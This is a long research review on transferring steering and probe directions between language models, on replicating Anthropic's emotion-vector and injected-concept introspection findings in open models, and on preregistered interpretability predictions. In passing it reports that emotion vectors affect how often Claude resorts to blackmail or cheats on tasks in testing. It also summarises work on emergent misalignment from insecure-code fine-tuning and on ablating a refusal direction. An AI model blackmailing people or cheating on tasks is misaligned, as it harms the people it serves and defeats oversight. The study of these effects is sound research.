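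They also prove a bound. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, the angle *θ* between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where *κ* is at least 1 and depends on the two models. The ordinary-question map covers the refusal direction at 0.88, which allows an error of up to 28° even when *κ* is 1 and rules out nothing when *κ* is above about 2.1. With all the task prompts, coverage rises to 0.995 and the limit at *κ* = 1 falls to about 6°.

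The text used to fit the map has to include the kind of text that the tool is applied to. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, yet the map recovered only 16 percent of the ARC gain. The map was fitted only on questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery tended to rise with coverage. The rank correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and for both sets of questions, but 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. But these runs share 11 models and a small number of prompt collections, so they amount to far fewer than 16,000 independent tests. Most of the correlation seems to come from differences between the collections. When Armstrong and colleagues held the ordinary-question map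 fixed and compared pairs of models, coverage had almost no correlation with refusal recovery (−0.05).

Coverage scores also aren't comparable across tools. The ordinary-question map covers the TruthfulQA direction less well than the refusal direction (0.64 against 0.88) but recovers more of the TruthfulQA direction's effect. A researcher can therefore use coverage to decide whether to collect more prompts, but not to choose a source model. To choose one, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target model's activations with mapped ones and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Picking the source that caused the least change raised average refusal recovery from 54 to 67 percent.

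### Whether coverage explains the earlier failures

Coverage best explains a result from three of the same researchers. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps on TruthfulQA questions and applied them to arithmetic problems. The maps had an average explained variance of −3.83, so they performed much worse than always predicting the average activation. The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular regions of activation space, and that a map fitted on one can't be reused for the other.

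The later study found the same failure. Maps fitted on one of nine domains had an R² of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the others. Fitting a single map on all nine domains avoided the problem, with an average R² of 0.47. The models do correspond on arithmetic, but the earlier maps were fitted without arithmetic data.

The results in Syed (2026), *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, are harder to explain. Syed trained four small models on insecure code, and afterwards they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. In each model, Syed took the difference between activations before and after this training as a misalignment direction, and mapped it to the other models. In six of the twelve model pairs, subtracting the mapped direction reduced the number of answers with code by 13 to 46 out of 115. But in all six, subtracting a random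 direction of the same length achieved at least half that reduction.

Syed fitted the maps only on activations from the original models, which may vary little along a direction created by the later training. That would explain why the mapped direction was no more specific than a random one. It doesn't explain why both had such large effects, since a direction with little variation in the fitting data should have little effect.

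The length of the vectors may be the reason. In Syed's tests, random directions had almost no effect when they were as long as a model's own misalignment direction, but a large effect when they were as long as a mapped one. If the mapped vectors were much longer, adding almost any vector of that length might disrupt the model's tendency to add code. Armstrong and colleagues instead scaled every direction to the target model's usual activation size. They also tested whether steering could produce refusals. A random disturbance is less likely to produce a refusal than to suppress an existing behavior. Nobody has calculated coverage for Syed's maps or repeated the experiment with task prompts added.

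Armstrong and colleagues cite two other studies. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters using maps trained on each task's own data, so their success fits the coverage account. Agarwal (2026) reported that steering across architectures works for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. The coverage account doesn't predict a size limit, and the two smallest targets in Armstrong and colleagues' study, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97 and 102 percent of their refusal effect. These results count against a general size limit but don't explain why steering worked less well in Agarwal's small models.

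*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that vectors for making a model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others when transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Coverage might also explain this result. If it does, most of the failures should be in languages that were rare in the text used to fit the map between the two models.

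### Probes and steering directions transfer differently

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a separate test on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted their maps on neutral text and tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Within each model, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it, so they carried the two between models separately.

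A steering direction is a change in the activations, so the map from the source model to the target model converts it directly. But a probe assigns a score to an activation. Using the source's probe on the target in effect meant mapping the target's activation back to the source and scoring it there, which required a second map fitted in the opposite direction.

The carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's above-chance performance, while the carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, Sadeghi and Becker had set thresholds in advance for calling a tool shared, and nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by those thresholds.

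Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 0.48 to 0.70 of the variance on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Adding unlabelled texts of those kinds to the data used to fit the maps would show how much of the loss is due to poor coverage.

### Shared information without a shared mechanism

Armstrong and colleagues say the transfer of the refusal direction shows that "the mechanism corresponds across models". Least squares could produce the 102 percent figure without any shared mechanism, so the figure is weaker evidence for this claim than it appears.

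If a linear score on the source's activations can label every prompt as harmful or harmless, the errors of a least-squares fit average to zero within each group. The map therefore sends the source's average activation for each group to the target's average for that group. It also sends the difference between the source's two averages to the difference between the target's, which is the target's refusal direction. This is exact only without the ridge penalty and for the prompts used to fit the map, but it should hold roughly for similar prompts. The source only has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it never refuses any.

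One of the 11 models, Mistral-7B, comes close to testing this. It refused only 9 percent of harmful prompts, and its own direction made it refuse only 20 percent of harmless ones. Armstrong and colleagues therefore excluded it as a target but kept it as a source. When the map included all the task prompts, all 500 runs, including those that started from Mistral, recovered at least 67 percent. So a direction from a model that rarely refuses can make other models refuse.

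The ARC results also look like a transfer of information. The two smallest source models recovered between −25 and 89 percent, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86 percent. A larger model is more likely to encode which answer is right, and the map can transfer that information regardless of how either model computes it.

The random directions can't show whether the result depends on what the source model learned, because they change the direction but keep a trained source. A source with random weights would be a better control. Méloux and colleagues found that such networks preserve enough of their input for probes to work, so a probe on one might separate harmful from harmless requests by their wording alone. If a direction from the random-weight source also recovered close to 100 percent, the result with task prompts would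 be almost no evidence of what the trained source had learned.

The lower figure of 54 percent may therefore be the better evidence that the models correspond. That map was fitted on ordinary questions, without the two groups of requests, so the regression could not directly match the groups' averages. It still carried about half of the refusal effect, while the random directions carried none. This suggests that the two models represent harmfulness in a similar relation to other concepts. Testing whether similar heads and neurons compute it or turn it into a refusal would require intervening on those components in both models.

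These results all show transfer through a fitted map rather than blind prediction, because the researchers used the target's activations to fit the map and the target's own refusal direction to choose the steering strength. In Qwen2.5-72B, they also moved the intervention to a later layer after finding that the model's own direction had no effect halfway through the layers.

A forecaster could still make a limited prediction about a twelfth model by fitting the map, calculating the coverage, and recording the expected recovery before steering the model. Among the refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95, 94 percent recovered at least 80 percent of the effect, so a prediction of at least 80 percent would probably succeed. Predicting that a source with random weights will recover well under 80 percent would be a much riskier test of whether the models share something they learned.

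## Findings from Claude tested on open-weight models

Fitting a map between two models requires activations from both, and outsiders can't get them from Claude, Anthropic's language model. When Anthropic reports something about Claude's internals, other researchers can only look for it in open-weight models, which anyone can download. They have done this for emotion vectors, models' reports of injected concepts, and circuit tracing. Nearly all of this evidence is replication in new models.

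### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token. They averaged the results for each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean of all the emotions to get one vector per emotion. They then removed from these vectors the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

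Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. In a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude, the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant people rate an emotion), and the second at 0.66 with arousal (how intense they rate it). Both correlations cover only the 45 emotions for which the researchers had human ratings.

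The more important claim is that emotion vectors causally affect Claude's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. They also report that emotion vectors influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail or cheats on tasks during testing.

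### The valence axis in three open models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's analysis on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Anthropic hadn't released the code, so they rebuilt the method from the description. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both models on both sets of stories. The first component correlated with valence at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

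These figures are close to Claude's 0.81, but each is the highest value from dozens of layers and two sets of stories, whereas Claude's comes from one layer that Anthropic used for most of its analyses. That layer is about two thirds of the way through Claude. At the same relative depth in Apertus, the correlation is between 0.57 and 0.72, depending on the stories and whether layer 21 or 22 is used. In Gemma, where the equivalent is layer 28 of 42, it is 0.02 with one set of stories and 0.10 with the other. A prediction that both models would have a strong valence axis at Claude's depth would therefore have held only for Apertus.

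In Gemma, the correlation falls from 0.83 in layer 16 to 0.14 in layer 17. The overall arrangement of the emotions changes much less, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two layers. Valence could still be present after layer 16 even if it isn't the direction along which the emotions differ most. A probe trained on human ratings could test this.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original more closely. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories using the original prompt, then ran them through the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Two thirds of the way through the model's layers, the first component correlated with valence at 0.72 and the second with arousal at 0.67. With only 45 emotions, the 95 percent interval for the valence correlation runs from 0.54 to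 0.85, so its difference from Claude's could easily be due to chance.

Hollowell nevertheless doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it became a stable second axis only in the later layers and only with the full list of emotions. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the arousal result also depends on which model wrote the stories. In both of the models they tested, the correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 on stories written by Apertus but reached more than 0.4 on stories written by Gemma.

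### What a valence axis is evidence of

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the axes surprising and treated the result as a sanity check. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns words into vectors, might show similar structure. Hollowell tested this by averaging Gemma's input embeddings for the words in each story, without running any of the model's layers. The first component already correlated with valence at 0.48. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 in the later layer. Arousal correlated at only 0.18, so it depends much more on the layers.

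He also shuffled the human ratings among the emotions 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched the real correlations, which rules out a chance match between the components and the ratings. The embedding test is more useful for a forecaster because it shows how much of the result comes from the vocabulary of the stories. A copy of Gemma with random weights would be another good null, because stories about joy and stories about delight share many words that even an untrained network could detect.

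*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derives a valence axis from nine emotion stories and, as a control, derives a second from the same stories with all the content words replaced by invented ones. The first axis could sort positive from negative text with a score above 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The second scored about 0.52. The axis therefore comes from the meaning of the words and not from the template of the stories, but this doesn't show that a model has to do much processing of those words.

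According to *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), an axis like this also appears in encoders for images, sound and recordings of human brain activity. In CLIP, an image encoder, an axis built from about 450 emotional pictures correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of 11,811 images, while random directions reached at most 0.11. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so it isn't independent of human text. Still, it is safe to predict that some layer of the next language model will have a main emotion axis that tracks valence. A successful prediction would therefore be little evidence of what that model shares with Claude.

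A prediction about behaviour would be much riskier. Neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Hollowell steered a model, so neither tested whether emotion vectors affect preferences or misconduct. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports causal effects that carry over between architectures, but it covers only six basic emotions, mainly in three models of about 8 billion parameters.

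### Injected concepts in Claude

The second finding concerns whether a model can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) made a vector for a concept such as "bread" and added it to Claude's residual stream. He told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each reported an injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one in 100 trials.

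A model steered towards bread will tend to talk about bread anyway, so naming the concept isn't enough. Lindsey therefore set four criteria. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The model must also internally represent the state as its own, instead of the state simply causing it to say "bread". Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

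### A null result and a positive one in the same model

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model. In 400 trials with an injection, no response met the criteria, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without one. At low strengths, the model wrote normally and didn't mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher concluded that the ability probably depends on how Anthropic trains Claude.

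Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a different result with the same Llama model. They injected 821 concepts at eight layers, and the model reported an injection in 4.3 to 31.7 percent of its coherent responses, depending on the layer. It had no false alarms in 50 controls.

| | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Llama 405B, null result | Llama 405B, positive result |
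|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 50 | 2 | 821 |
| Injection depth | Best at about two thirds | 56 to 79% | 16 to 71% |
| What counts | Reports an injection and names the concept | All four criteria | Reporting and naming, scored separately |
| Which responses | All trials | All trials | Coherent responses only |
| Result | About 20% | 0 of 400 | Up to 31.7% report it, up to 12.9% name it |

The disagreement is most likely due to injection depth. The null study injected mainly at layer 84 of 126, to match the position that worked in Claude, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found the highest rate at layer 30, less than a quarter of the way through, and the lowest at layer 70, in the part of the model the null study searched.

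The scoring also differs. Lederman and Mahowald dropped garbled and off-topic responses, which were common at high strengths, so their 31.7 percent would be lower as a share of all trials. The 400 trials included only 20 per concept at each strength with each of two prompts. If the true rate were 20 percent at the best strength, all 20 trials would fail about 1 percent of the time. The bigger weakness is that the study used only two concepts.

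### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald don't think these models can tell what has been injected. When Qwen3-235B, their other model, reported an injection and named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21 percent. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should resemble the injected concept. Correct guesses also came later in the response than wrong ones, as one would expect if the steering gradually pulled the model towards the concept.

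In another test with Qwen, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. The model reported injections about as often as before, but for injections at layer 50 and later it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct answers at those layers seem to come from continued steering. But between layers 20 and 40, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often the model mentioned the concept. The "apple" result is therefore better evidence for their conclusion than this test.

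The detection may be partly an artefact. At many layers, Qwen agreed that another model had received an injection as often as it agreed that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, with a strong injection, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 percent of the time, and it agreed in 16 percent of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains.

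A second independent researcher looked for the same problem in 14 open models by measuring how much lower the logit for "yes" was than the logit for "no". This can detect changes that don't show up in the answers. If an injection cuts the lead of "no" from 10 logits to 4, the model will still choose "no" over "yes" about 98 percent of the time. On average, injections moved the models towards "yes" as much on questions like "Is the Earth flat?" as on the question about injected thoughts. When the right answer was "yes", injections tended to move the models towards "no". An injection seems to weaken the model's preference for whichever answer it would have given.

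Individual models differed widely from that average. In some, the shift was several logits bigger for the question about injections, and in others it was several logits smaller. Lederman and Mahowald ran a similar check on their two models and found that injections made "yes" less likely on plain factual questions. So a general loss of confidence may explain the reports in some models but not in others. The 14-model study's results on content do match theirs, since no model shifted significantly further towards "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named an unrelated one.

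### Where the ability comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), on which Lindsey was an adviser, investigates which stage of training produces the ability to detect injections. Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that its developers had published from each stage. The base model and the version trained to imitate example answers both often reported an injection, whether or not there was one. The first version to tell the two cases apart came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

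Macar and colleagues then ran the training themselves, starting from the version trained only on examples. The table shows how much more often the resulting models reported an injection when there was one than when there wasn't.

| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
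| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

This claim has the form "training under these conditions produces X", and it could easily fail in another model. It predicts that a model trained only on example answers won't have the ability, however large it is. Ordinary preference data was enough to produce the ability in OLMo, so the claim doesn't support the idea that only Anthropic's training can produce it.

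Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. In Gemma3-27B, removing the direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent. The researchers traced detection to two groups of features. One group responds to the injection and suppresses the other, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". A model's features could therefore respond to an injection even when the model answers "no".

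They also tested whether some vectors just push the model towards "yes". If a single direction caused every report, a vector and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger one. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two concept vectors triggered a report in both directions 23 percent of the time. This counts against a single "yes" direction, but not against a general loss of confidence, which either vector could cause. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule out a loss of confidence either, because nothing disturbs the model in a trial without an injection, so the control has to be a different question asked during an injection.

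### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLP layers with substitutes whose features are easier to interpret, then maps how those features lead to an output. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode described joint work on the method that August. The same two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, appear in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from another company.

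Goodfire tried the method on how GPT-2 small compares years, a simple mechanism that researchers had already worked out by other means. Researchers train substitutes for the original layers separately for each model, and the substitutes never reproduce those layers exactly. If researchers don't find a circuit from Claude in an open model, the model may lack it or the substitutes may have missed it. Testing the method on a known mechanism helps them interpret such failures.

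### Reading a failed replication

A replication on an open model changes the architecture, size, training data and post-training all at once, and often the prompts, numerical precision and intervention strength too. The method alone can also change the results a lot. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used one fixed method and found that the arrangement of 21 emotions was similar across five families of small models, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Jeong then kept the model the same and varied the method. When the vectors came from text that the model was writing, changing settings such as the number of prompts, the layer and the token position reduced the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03, so two teams could get unrelated results from identical weights.

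A failed test should count more against a claim when the test was more likely to find a real effect. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 0.50, and a model without the ability would pass 2 percent of the time. If a model with the ability would pass 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers the claim's probability to 0.09. If the researcher has probably picked the wrong layer, so that a model with the ability would pass only 30 percent of the time, a failure lowers it only to 0.42. The null result on Llama looks more like the second case.

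Sun and colleagues used 27 emotions and found no single component for arousal in three open models. Hollowell found that the size of the list was enough to explain why their result differed from his. When he changed only the length of his list, cutting it to 27 emotions, the correlation between the second component and arousal fell from 0.67 to a median of 0.43, and arousal moved off that component in about two of every three random subsets.

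Hollowell tried to match 12 emotional scenarios to the right emotion vectors, but his planned method got none of them right. After he corrected for differences in the vectors' baselines, the right emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 in all 12 cases. He calls this a clue rather than a finding because he chose the correction after seeing the failure.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that they expected their broad findings to generalise while the details might vary, a prediction that almost any result would fit. They and Lindsey could have made much more specific predictions, some of which can already be checked against results from open models.

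| Outcome that could have been fixed in advance | Result in open models |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of the way through, the main emotion axis correlates with valence at 0.6 or more | Yes in Gemma-2-27B, mixed in Apertus-8B, no in Gemma-4-E4B |
| At the same depth, the second axis correlates with arousal at 0.5 or more | Yes in Gemma-2-27B, no in the other two |
| The valence correlation is higher than in the model's own embeddings | Yes in Gemma-2-27B (0.72 against 0.48) |
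| Models report an injection more often when there is one | Yes in Llama 405B at the layers that Lederman and Mahowald tested, and in OLMo after DPO |
| "Yes" gains more when the question names the injected concept | No significant gain in any of 14 models |
| Adding the "blissful" vector raises a model's preference for an activity, and "hostile" lowers it | Not tested in the three emotion-vector models |

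The 0.6 and 0.5 are only examples, and anyone who picks them now already knows the results. A forecaster also needs a rule for choosing the layer, since using the same relative depth as in Claude worked in Gemma-2-27B but not in Gemma-4-E4B or Llama. One option is to choose the layer and strength using half of the concepts, then test on the other half.

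## Predictions fixed before the test models were examined

Very few researchers have recorded predictions about a model's internals before looking inside the model. Those who have done so differ in how much they had already seen, and several of the best-documented predictions were wrong.

### Forecasts about models that already existed

An early attempt dates from the beginning of 2023, when a team led by Alex Turner was studying a 15-layer network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Before the team published anything, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to put probabilities on what it would find. One question was whether a linear probe about halfway through the network would recover the cheese's position with more than 70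 percent accuracy. Two readers put the chances at 60 and 70 percent. They disagreed much more about whether someone could easily send the mouse to chosen squares in most mazes by editing activations by hand. One gave a 75 percent chance that this was impossible, and the other gave 7 percent.

The team members had recorded their own predictions throughout the project, and Turner promised to publish the results whatever they were. But the team had already finished its first phase of experiments, and one of the two readers had discussed the results with the team. Some questions also had no clear test. One reader, asked how likely the team was to "conclude" that the network combined two policies, answered "conclude what you want". All the questions concerned one network, so even a perfect set of answers would be little evidence about any other network.

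*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in language models' mathematics. Before calculating any held-out result for a model, the researchers committed a document that fixed the layers to test, the recipe for the steering direction and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. They reported every outcome, including the misses. This kept them from fitting their claims to particular problems, but the held-out data were new problems for the same models. Jiang and Zhang also registered their main predictions about Mamba-2 before running the interventions, and added the comparison with Pythia as a dated amendment before running it. They added several of their controls only during revision, after seeing the main results.

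Predictions fixed before a model is trained can't be based on looking inside it. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which tested for physical structure inside networks that model fluids, committed its first set of predictions before training any of the networks. The researchers changed one selection rule seven minutes later, after two very short trial runs and before any evaluation.

Outsiders can do the same with commercial models by waiting for the next release. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried its protocol on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered the protocol and a rule for which future models would count, and it later ran the protocol on the six eligible models that appeared after that date. It measured only outputs, but the same design could test predictions about the internals of open-weight models.

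### Three hundred fresh recurrent networks

The clearest success comes from networks much simpler than a language model. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes testing a claimed mechanism in three stages called predict, intervene and validate. The example is a mechanism in Elman networks, the simplest kind of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers *h*:

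$$h_{t+1}=\tanh\left(W h_t+u_{x_t}\right)$$

Here *W* is a matrix of weights and $u_{x_t}$ is a vector that depends on the current symbol. Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The claimed mechanism is an input-invariant dimension, an entry of *h* that hardly changes whichever symbol comes next.

Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?* probably concerns the same mechanism and explains how it can arise. If two symbols produce inputs to tanh that differ by Δ*z* and average *z*, the resulting values of the entry differ by roughly sech²(*z*) × |Δ*z*|. An input difference of 1 changes the entry by almost 1 at *z* = 0, but by only about 0.01 at *z* = 3, where tanh is nearly flat and the entry stays close to 1.

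Such an entry can permanently record that the answer is yes. For example, if the network has to accept every string that contains "abc", the answer stays yes once "abc" has appeared. A network with an entry stuck near 1 can therefore keep giving the right answer on strings far longer than any in its training data.

For the first stage, Bugaud registered a criterion for recognising the mechanism before generating the test data, then applied it to 300 freshly trained networks. The criterion had an AUROC of 0.97, which means it scores a randomly chosen network with the predicted property (presumably that it still works on longer strings) higher than a randomly chosen network without it 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

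Bugaud had also registered a cut-off. Of the networks that passed it, 97.8 percent had the property (the precision), and these made up 92.0 percent of all the networks that had it (the recall). Precision tends to be higher when the property is common. If both percentages are simple counts over the 300 networks, at least 237 networks must have had the property for the counts to be whole numbers. A rule that passed every network would then have a precision of at least 79 percent. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the property is, so it is more informative here.

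Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses against registered thresholds and rejected 13, which shows that the thresholds were hard to meet. But the successful criterion was also one of many tries. If all 15 hypotheses had been false and each had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, two or more would have passed about 17 percent of the time. An AUROC of 0.97 on 300 networks is far too high to come from that kind of luck, but readers need to know that 15 hypotheses were tested to judge the result.

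In the second stage, Bugaud edited the networks' weights to disrupt the mechanism, with controls for other effects of the edit, and all 393 edits broke the behaviour. In the third stage, Bugaud tested the claim at 12.5 times the original scale without changing any settings, and it held in all 160 cases.

This blind prediction about new model instances is backed by interventions and meets the standard for a narrow scope. The theory in Bugaud's other paper also predicts where the mechanism should be missing. Some tasks have no state that makes the answer a permanent yes, such as tracking whether the network has seen an even number of some symbol. On these tasks, a network provably can't satisfy this kind of guarantee. All 350 networks succeeded across 42 patterns with a permanent yes. At most 7 percent succeeded across 12 patterns without one, although 63 to 100 percent of networks learned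 those patterns under ordinary training.

*Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* describes a similar guarantee and a training recipe derived from it. The recipe had worked at smaller task sizes, and the researchers predicted that it would also work at size 12. All 20 networks trained with it succeeded, and none of the 20 trained without it did. The recipe also partly worked on GRUs and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep. But only 1 of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs satisfied the guarantee, so those networks apparently need a different explanation.

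### When a transformer keeps track of the world

A transformer trained only on the moves of the board game Othello learns to represent the state of the board. In June 2026, an independent researcher published a test of a general rule for when this happens. The rule is that a feature is in the residual stream if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. The researcher had developed the rule while working on several kinds of data, including Othello games and Bach's music, and then used it to make predictions about two new kinds.

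The first new kind was paths through mazes. To choose the next step, a model needs the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. On 27 May 2026, the researcher predicted, in a commit to a public repository, that the accuracy of a probe for the starting cell late in the path would be at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained copy. The researcher then trained a six-layer model with 2 million parameters on 100,000 mazes. The probe's accuracy was 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, so the prediction failed.

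The researcher weakened the rule by adding an exception, called carry-through. Attention copies forward tokens from fixed places in the input whether or not they are useful, so features of those tokens should persist. Features the model would have to compute should still be absent unless it needs them. On 31 May, before downloading the logs of a NASA web server, the researcher committed two predictions about them based on the revised rule.

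| Feature | Prediction for the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of the maze | At most 0.10 | 0.152 |
| Size of the first request in a session | At least 0.10 | 0.168 |
| Number of large responses so far | At most 0.10 | 0.291, or 0.220 after allowing for position |

The count of large responses rises with position in the session, and a trained model tracks position better than an untrained one. The researcher therefore checked whether position could explain the result. Adjusting for position reduced the gap but left it at more than twice the limit. This check was not in the registered plan and could have changed the outcome in the rule's favor, but the prediction still failed.

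Carry-through has passed one test, not two as the researcher counts. The maze result shouldn't count because it prompted the researcher to invent carry-through, so it had no chance of refuting it. The prediction that did succeed was also fairly safe, since moving information between positions is what attention does. The researcher gives carry-through only about a 40 percent chance of passing the next serious test.

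The failures are not conclusive either. As a control, the researcher trained models on shuffled data. On the server logs, these models were about as uncertain about the next token as the models trained on the real data. The order of the log entries therefore seems to have helped very little, which makes it hard to say what predicting the next token "required". The researcher also had no direct check, in either new domain, that the model had learned to produce valid next steps.

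Even so, the dated commits were useful, because without them the researcher could have presented carry-through as the original hypothesis and reported two successes and one puzzling exception.

### McCann's four pass marks

Setting a pass mark in advance does little good if the test can't fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann proposes that copies of a model trained from different random seeds differ by a rotation. The paper uses four numerical pass marks to compare a trained network with a description of its algorithm that is precise enough to run. McCann applied them to the tiny transformer that checks nested brackets.

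| Pass mark | What McCann compares | Required | Result within one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Output probabilities | Difference (KL divergence) below 0.0001 | About 0.00017, a narrow failure |
| Parametric | Weights, after undoing arbitrary differences | Squared error below 0.001 | Zero by construction |
| Causal | Predicted and measured effects of patching each component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passes by construction |
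| Predictive | Predicted and measured effects of ablating each component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passes by construction |

The description can't fail the parametric test, because the test amounts to comparing the trained network with itself. McCann produced the description by slightly simplifying that network's weights and labelling its parts, instead of writing an algorithm by hand and compiling it into a network as originally planned.

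Passing the causal and predictive tests became automatic when McCann changed the method of prediction. The plan specified attribution patching, which uses the slope of the loss at an activation's current value to estimate the effect of changing that activation. On five seeds, these estimates correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59, far from the required 0.99. McCann replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, which add up the slope along the whole path from the activation's current value to its new one.

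If the loss is *x*² and an intervention moves *x* from 0 to 1, the slope at the start is 0, so attribution patching predicts no change. The loss actually rises by 1. Integrated gradients give

$$\int_0^1 2x\,dx=1$$

which is exactly right, and always will be, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. The method needs the loss all along the path, including at the end, so it has in effect already measured what it predicts. McCann says openly that these passes show only that the calculations work. Only the behavioural test could have failed, and there McCann compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, so the test mainly measures how well the network learned the task.

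McCann calls a change to the training penalty the project's only deviation from the plan. But the description and the method of prediction also changed, and this affected the tests much more. The pass mark stayed at 0.99 but was applied to a different quantity.

The tests become informative when McCann uses one seed to predict another. In this version, the correlations between aligned seeds were 0.52 to 0.69, and even the highest accounts for less than half of the variation. The networks also failed the parametric test, although McCann had given them identical input and output weights to make them easier to compare. The alignment uses the second network's weights, so this evidence comes from transfer through a fitted map. But the pass mark was fixed, and the claim that the two networks' components do the same jobs clearly fell short of it.

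### A prediction that works for the wrong reason

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers independently on an artificial classification task. On inputs unlike the training data, the models followed several different rules. Some generalised hierarchically, following the nested structure of the input. The researchers looked for signs in each model's attention on familiar inputs that would predict which rule it followed on unfamiliar ones.

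The researchers found that a model was likely to generalise hierarchically if its attention formed hierarchical patterns on familiar inputs. In some of these models, however, ablation showed that the hierarchical rule didn't depend on those patterns, so the researchers could predict a model's behaviour from a part of it that wasn't responsible for that behaviour.

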